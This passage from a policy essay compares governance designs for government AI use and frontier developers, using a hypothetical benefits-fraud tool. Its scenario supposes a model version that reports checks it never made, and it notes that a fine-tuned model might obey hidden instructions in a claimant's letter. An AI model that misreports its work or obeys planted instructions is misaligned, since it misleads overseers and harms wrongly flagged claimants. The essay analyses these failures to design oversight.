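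The Council of Europe's own Parliamentary Assembly regretted the result. CAIDP's *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty* reports that the Assembly saw the unequal treatment as a potentially significant loophole. Stoyanova finds the two options for private actors hard to distinguish, and quotes the official explanatory report as allowing "voluntary measures". A government could therefore argue that an accord like the White House one, which has no penalties, meets its duty on frontier developers.

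Countries have already taken different approaches to private actors. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* records that Norway will apply the treaty's obligations to private actors, while Ukraine will take other measures. The EU will rely on the AI Act.

Article 14 would help claimants most. When a system significantly affects human rights, countries must ensure that the people affected can get enough information to contest decisions that the system made or "substantially informed", and that they can complain to an authority. "Substantially informed" would cover many cases in which an official makes the final decision. But the article requires remedies only to the extent that a country's other international obligations already do, and only in ways that fit its legal system.

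The treaty does not cover national defence, and it lets countries exclude activities that protect national security. It also does not cover research on systems not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights. A test model that gets into a health portal, as one of OpenAI's did in June, might well fall under that exception.

The convention is not yet in force. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. The Council of Europe's *Framework Convention Marks Two Years* (2026) reports 21 signatures, including those of the United States, Canada and Japan. The EU became the first party in May 2026, but its ratification does not count towards the three because it is not a member state. The Dutch database showed no other ratification in late October.

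### Xavier's triggers for public bodies

*Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026) takes a method from developers' safety frameworks and adapts it for ministries, courts and large agencies. The proposal has six layers.

1. Capability intelligence: the institution monitors what new models can do, such as how long they can work on their own.
2. Risk tiering: it sorts each use by the type of risk, the sensitivity of the sector and how easily it could reverse a mistake.
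3. Conditional controls: it sets "if-then" triggers in advance that tighten access, bring in independent reviewers or suspend the system automatically.
4. Defence in depth: it combines several safeguards, such as logs, access limits and simulated attacks, because any one of them may fail.
5. Sociotechnical implementation: it redesigns the work around the tool, which includes training staff and deciding who can override the output.
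6. Learning and revision: it reviews everything on a fixed cycle, such as every three or six months, including near misses and model updates.

The third layer would require an agency to decide in advance how much harm is too much, which neither OMB's impact assessment nor the EU's does. Suppose the benefits agency investigates every flagged claim. It could set a rule that if 170 or more of the latest 200 turn out to be honest, nobody acts on new flags until an outside reviewer has examined the tool.

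In a normal batch, about 153 claims would be honest, so the rule would raise a false alarm less than 1% of the time. If an update doubled the share of honest claims that the tool flags, from 3% to 6%, the expected number of honest claims in a batch would rise to about 174. The rule would then detect the problem in the next full batch about four times out of five. The tool would flag 200 claims in around 11 days, so the agency could discover the problem long before its next quarterly test, provided its investigators kept up.

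Xavier says that the framework is a synthesis and that he has not tested it. He also leaves each institution to set the numbers, which is the hardest part. A manager under pressure to save money could set the trigger at 195 out of 200. Companies can rewrite their own thresholds, as Anthropic did, and agencies could do the same unless an inspector general or another outsider had to approve the change.

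The first layer also looks unrealistic for most agencies. A benefits office with five technical staff cannot follow progress in autonomous hacking. One central unit could track it for the whole government and send agencies a short warning when a new ability affects their work, for example if models become good at forging payslips.

### Arguments for a single framework

*Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process* (Habuka and Socol de la Osa, 2025) makes one of the most detailed cases for bringing the rules together. It starts from the G7's voluntary 2023 code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. It proposes adding guidance on government use, extending the code to deployers and users, and giving people harmed by AI a way to seek redress.

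Supporters of a single framework argue first for common terms. "High-risk" in the EU, "high-impact" in the United States and "high-impact" in South Korea have three different meanings, so a contractor that sells the same fraud tool in all three places has to analyse it three times. Governments also disagree on what makes a model "advanced". A common glossary would save money and make it easier to compare countries' experiences.

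A framework that covered a system from training to use would also leave fewer gaps between developer and deployer. It would make someone responsible from the start for the contractor's prompts and database links, which the agency and the developer might both fail to examine closely.

Test results could also be shared more widely. Habuka and Socol de la Osa suggest the British government's algorithmic transparency standard as a possible model for companies' transparency reports. If developers and agencies filled in matching forms, an agency could copy the entry on hidden instructions directly from the developer's. This is a good example of what companies could learn from public bodies, though public bodies usually borrow from companies, as with Xavier's triggers.

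Their proposals for redress are bolder, suggesting that G7 governments could discuss moving the burden of proof away from victims and setting up quick, cheap ways to settle disputes. A claimant whose medical note was misread would benefit from both.

The Parliamentary Assembly objects to the treaty more on principle. Someone who loses a job because of a company's software may suffer as much as someone who loses a benefit because of a government agency's, so it is hard to see why only the second should have the treaty's full protection.

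These are good arguments, but they support different conclusions. A glossary and matching forms need only common standards, which two separate sets of rules could share. The Assembly's argument about people whom companies harm directly is strong for employers and banks, but does little to show that a welfare office and a company guarding model weights need the same rules.

### Arguments against

Government agencies and developers have different duties. An agency owes its claimants lawful decisions and the reasons for them. Xavier insists that governments can't shift that responsibility to vendors, and wants governments to record what each developer, contractor and official must do. If one code only told all of them to "ensure human oversight", the developer could say that oversight was the contractor's job, and the contractor could say it was the agency's.

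Habuka and Socol de la Osa recognise the problem and call for work on how to divide responsibility and liability. Such work would help, but a code that spelled out each organisation's duties would start to resemble several separate codes published together.

The risks are also hard to measure on one scale. Suppose the fraud tool costs each of its 2,970 wrongly flagged claimants $200 a year in lost time and delayed payments, or about $600,000 in total. Suppose also that a frontier model has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of contributing to a disaster that costs $100 billion. The model's expected cost is $10 million a year, about 17 times as much. A regulator that ranked risks by expected cost would look at the model before the fraud tool, and would never reach an agency that wrongly flagged only 50 people.

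Human rights law avoids this result because a person's right to a fair decision does not depend on how many others the agency has wronged. The same reasoning works badly for a decision about releasing a model, where the size of the possible harm matters a great deal and nobody can yet identify the victims.

Bengio and colleagues give a scientific reason for separating the subjects. They cite the Bletchley Declaration, issued by governments at the first AI safety summit in 2023, which mentioned both frontier dangers and broader concerns such as fairness and privacy. They limited their 2026 report to frontier dangers, partly because rigorous analysis is especially valuable where uncertainty is high. They make no policy recommendations, so their reasoning supports specialised expertise more than separate laws.

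Remedies also differ, since a tribunal can restore a benefit but cannot retrieve stolen model weights. A common regulator would also have to police the government while that government was both regulating AI companies and buying from them. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows how badly the roles of regulator and customer can conflict.

The most common complaint about shared principles is that they are too general to decide anything. Habuka and Socol de la Osa, who favour a common framework, concede that the G7 code lacks the detail to guide anyone effectively. But a 2020 Council of Europe study, cited by Stoyanova, warned that detailed duties might be premature, discourage countries from joining and obstruct innovation.

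She answers the complaint by arguing that abstract duties are not necessarily weak, because courts can use the treaty's principles to interpret human rights law. The SyRI ruling supports her. It rested on a short legal provision on private life from 1950, which was no more detailed than the OECD's principles, but people could take the government to court under it. A general principle can therefore decide a case if someone has the authority to apply it, but the OECD's principles and the G7 code have no court to enforce them.

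### Three designs and one fraud tool

Suppose the developer discovers that one version of its model sometimes reports checks it never made. The fraud tool has used that version for six weeks and has flagged about 450 claims, some because the model reported confirming a second income when it had not opened the employer's records. Three designs would handle this differently.

| Design | Who must act | What they must know | Who can complain |
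|---|---|---|---|
| One code for everyone | Developer, contractor and agency, all under the same principles | Whatever each considers relevant to its role | Depends on other law |
| One law with two tracks, as in the EU | Developer for the model; contractor and agency for the tool | Developer's documentation, contractor's instructions, agency's own records | Contractor to the AI Office; claimant to a national authority |
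| Two frameworks with required information transfer | Developer for the warning; agency for the claims | Which version each tool uses, what went wrong and when | Agency about a missing warning; claimant about the decision |

Hong Kong's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) is an example of a single code for government and other organisations. It began as guidance for government departments, and the Digital Policy Office then removed or adjusted the government-specific terms so that any organisation could use it. It has twelve principles, an impact assessment template and three layers of internal review. It also calls for a clearly identifiable accountable party, which is better than leaving everyone vaguely responsible.

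But the principles give little help with the faulty version. Reliability and transparency both suggest that someone should act, without specifying who or how. A developer might honestly believe that a paragraph in its next system card was enough, and the agency might never read it. An anti-fraud manager and a wrongly accused claimant could both appeal to the principle that AI should promote the common good.

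The two-track law does better because it specifies who owes what to whom. The developer must keep its documentation current for the contractor, which must monitor how its tool performs and correct faults. The agency must follow the contractor's instructions and watch for problems. The warning can therefore reach the benefits office, but it passes through two companies, and a contractor that fears losing the contract has a reason to play it down.

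Under the third design, OMB would keep its rules for agencies and legislators would keep theirs for developers, but the law would require agencies and developers to share certain information. Agencies would tell the developer, through the contractor if necessary, which version of a model they rely on. The developer would have to warn agencies directly about serious faults and notify them before replacing a version. Agencies would also send the developer anonymised descriptions of errors found through appeals.

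The benefits office could then pull and recheck the 450 files. At two hours each, this would take one official about 900 hours, or half a year. That is a lot for a small office, but much less than rechecking every claim since it started using the tool.

Xavier comes closest to this design. He expects good regulation to depend more on instruments that work together, such as documentation, evaluation standards and reporting duties, than on one exhaustive statute. The European two-track law already contains some of the same transfers, so the difference between the two designs is smaller than it appears in the table.

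Developers would reasonably object that a company with thousands of customers can't contact each one individually, and that a detailed warning could teach attackers how to exploit a fault. Carmakers handle a similar problem by recording who bought which car so that they can announce a recall. A developer could send an automatic notice naming the version and the kind of task affected, and share the technical details only with customers who needed them. Sending too many notices would make them useless, so the duty should cover only faults that could change a decision about someone.

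A transfer between organisations does not by itself help the claimants. The agency could correct the 450 files, or decide that rechecking them cost too much, and the claimants would never find out. The transfer has to include the claimants too. A letter saying "we used faulty software on your claim and are checking it again" would let them appeal if the second check also went wrong.

The last of the three designs would be the easiest for the United States to adopt in stages. OMB could make agencies record the model version and require a warning clause in new contracts without waiting for Congress, but a duty that binds developers directly would need legislation.

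### Agencies that train their own models

All three designs assume that the developer and the agency are separate, but sometimes they aren't. In September 2025 two Swiss public universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, a general-purpose language model with up to 70 billion parameters. A benefits agency is more likely to download an existing model than to build one, and then fine-tune it, which means training it a little further on the agency's own data.

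Suppose the agency fine-tunes a model with 400 billion parameters on 100,000 old claims of 5,000 tokens each. This takes about 1.2 × 10²¹ operations by the usual estimate. The European Commission's guidelines treat an organisation that modifies a model as its new developer only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the original training took 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, the agency would use about one ten-thousandth of that limit.

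Under EU law, the agency would therefore have none of a developer's duties for the model, though it could still be the provider of a high-risk system once the postponed rules apply. In the United States, Vought's memo covers AI that agencies develop themselves, so its high-impact practices would apply. SB 53's heaviest duties would not apply, because they are for large companies.

The limit makes sense for systemic risk, since a little training on benefit claims is unlikely to create a new cyberweapon. But fine-tuning can weaken a model's existing safeguards even when the new data are harmless. The agency's version might follow hidden instructions in a claimant's letter that the original would have ignored, and the developer's system card would no longer reliably describe how it behaves. If the agency runs the model on its own computers, it also has to protect the weights from theft and correct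 any faults itself.

An agency in this position needs parts of both frameworks, and that need is the best argument for a single framework. The agency should repeat the developer's tests on the model it has changed and assess the effects on claimants. Different teams should do the testing and the assessment, because officials who spent a year building a model will find it hard to recommend against using it.

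Privacy needs particular care because the model may memorise the claims it learns from. Before training, the agency could add 50 invented claimants, with names and bank details, to the files. Its testers could then try to make the model reveal those details. If it revealed any, the agency should assume that it could also reveal real claimants' details, and not give the public access to it.
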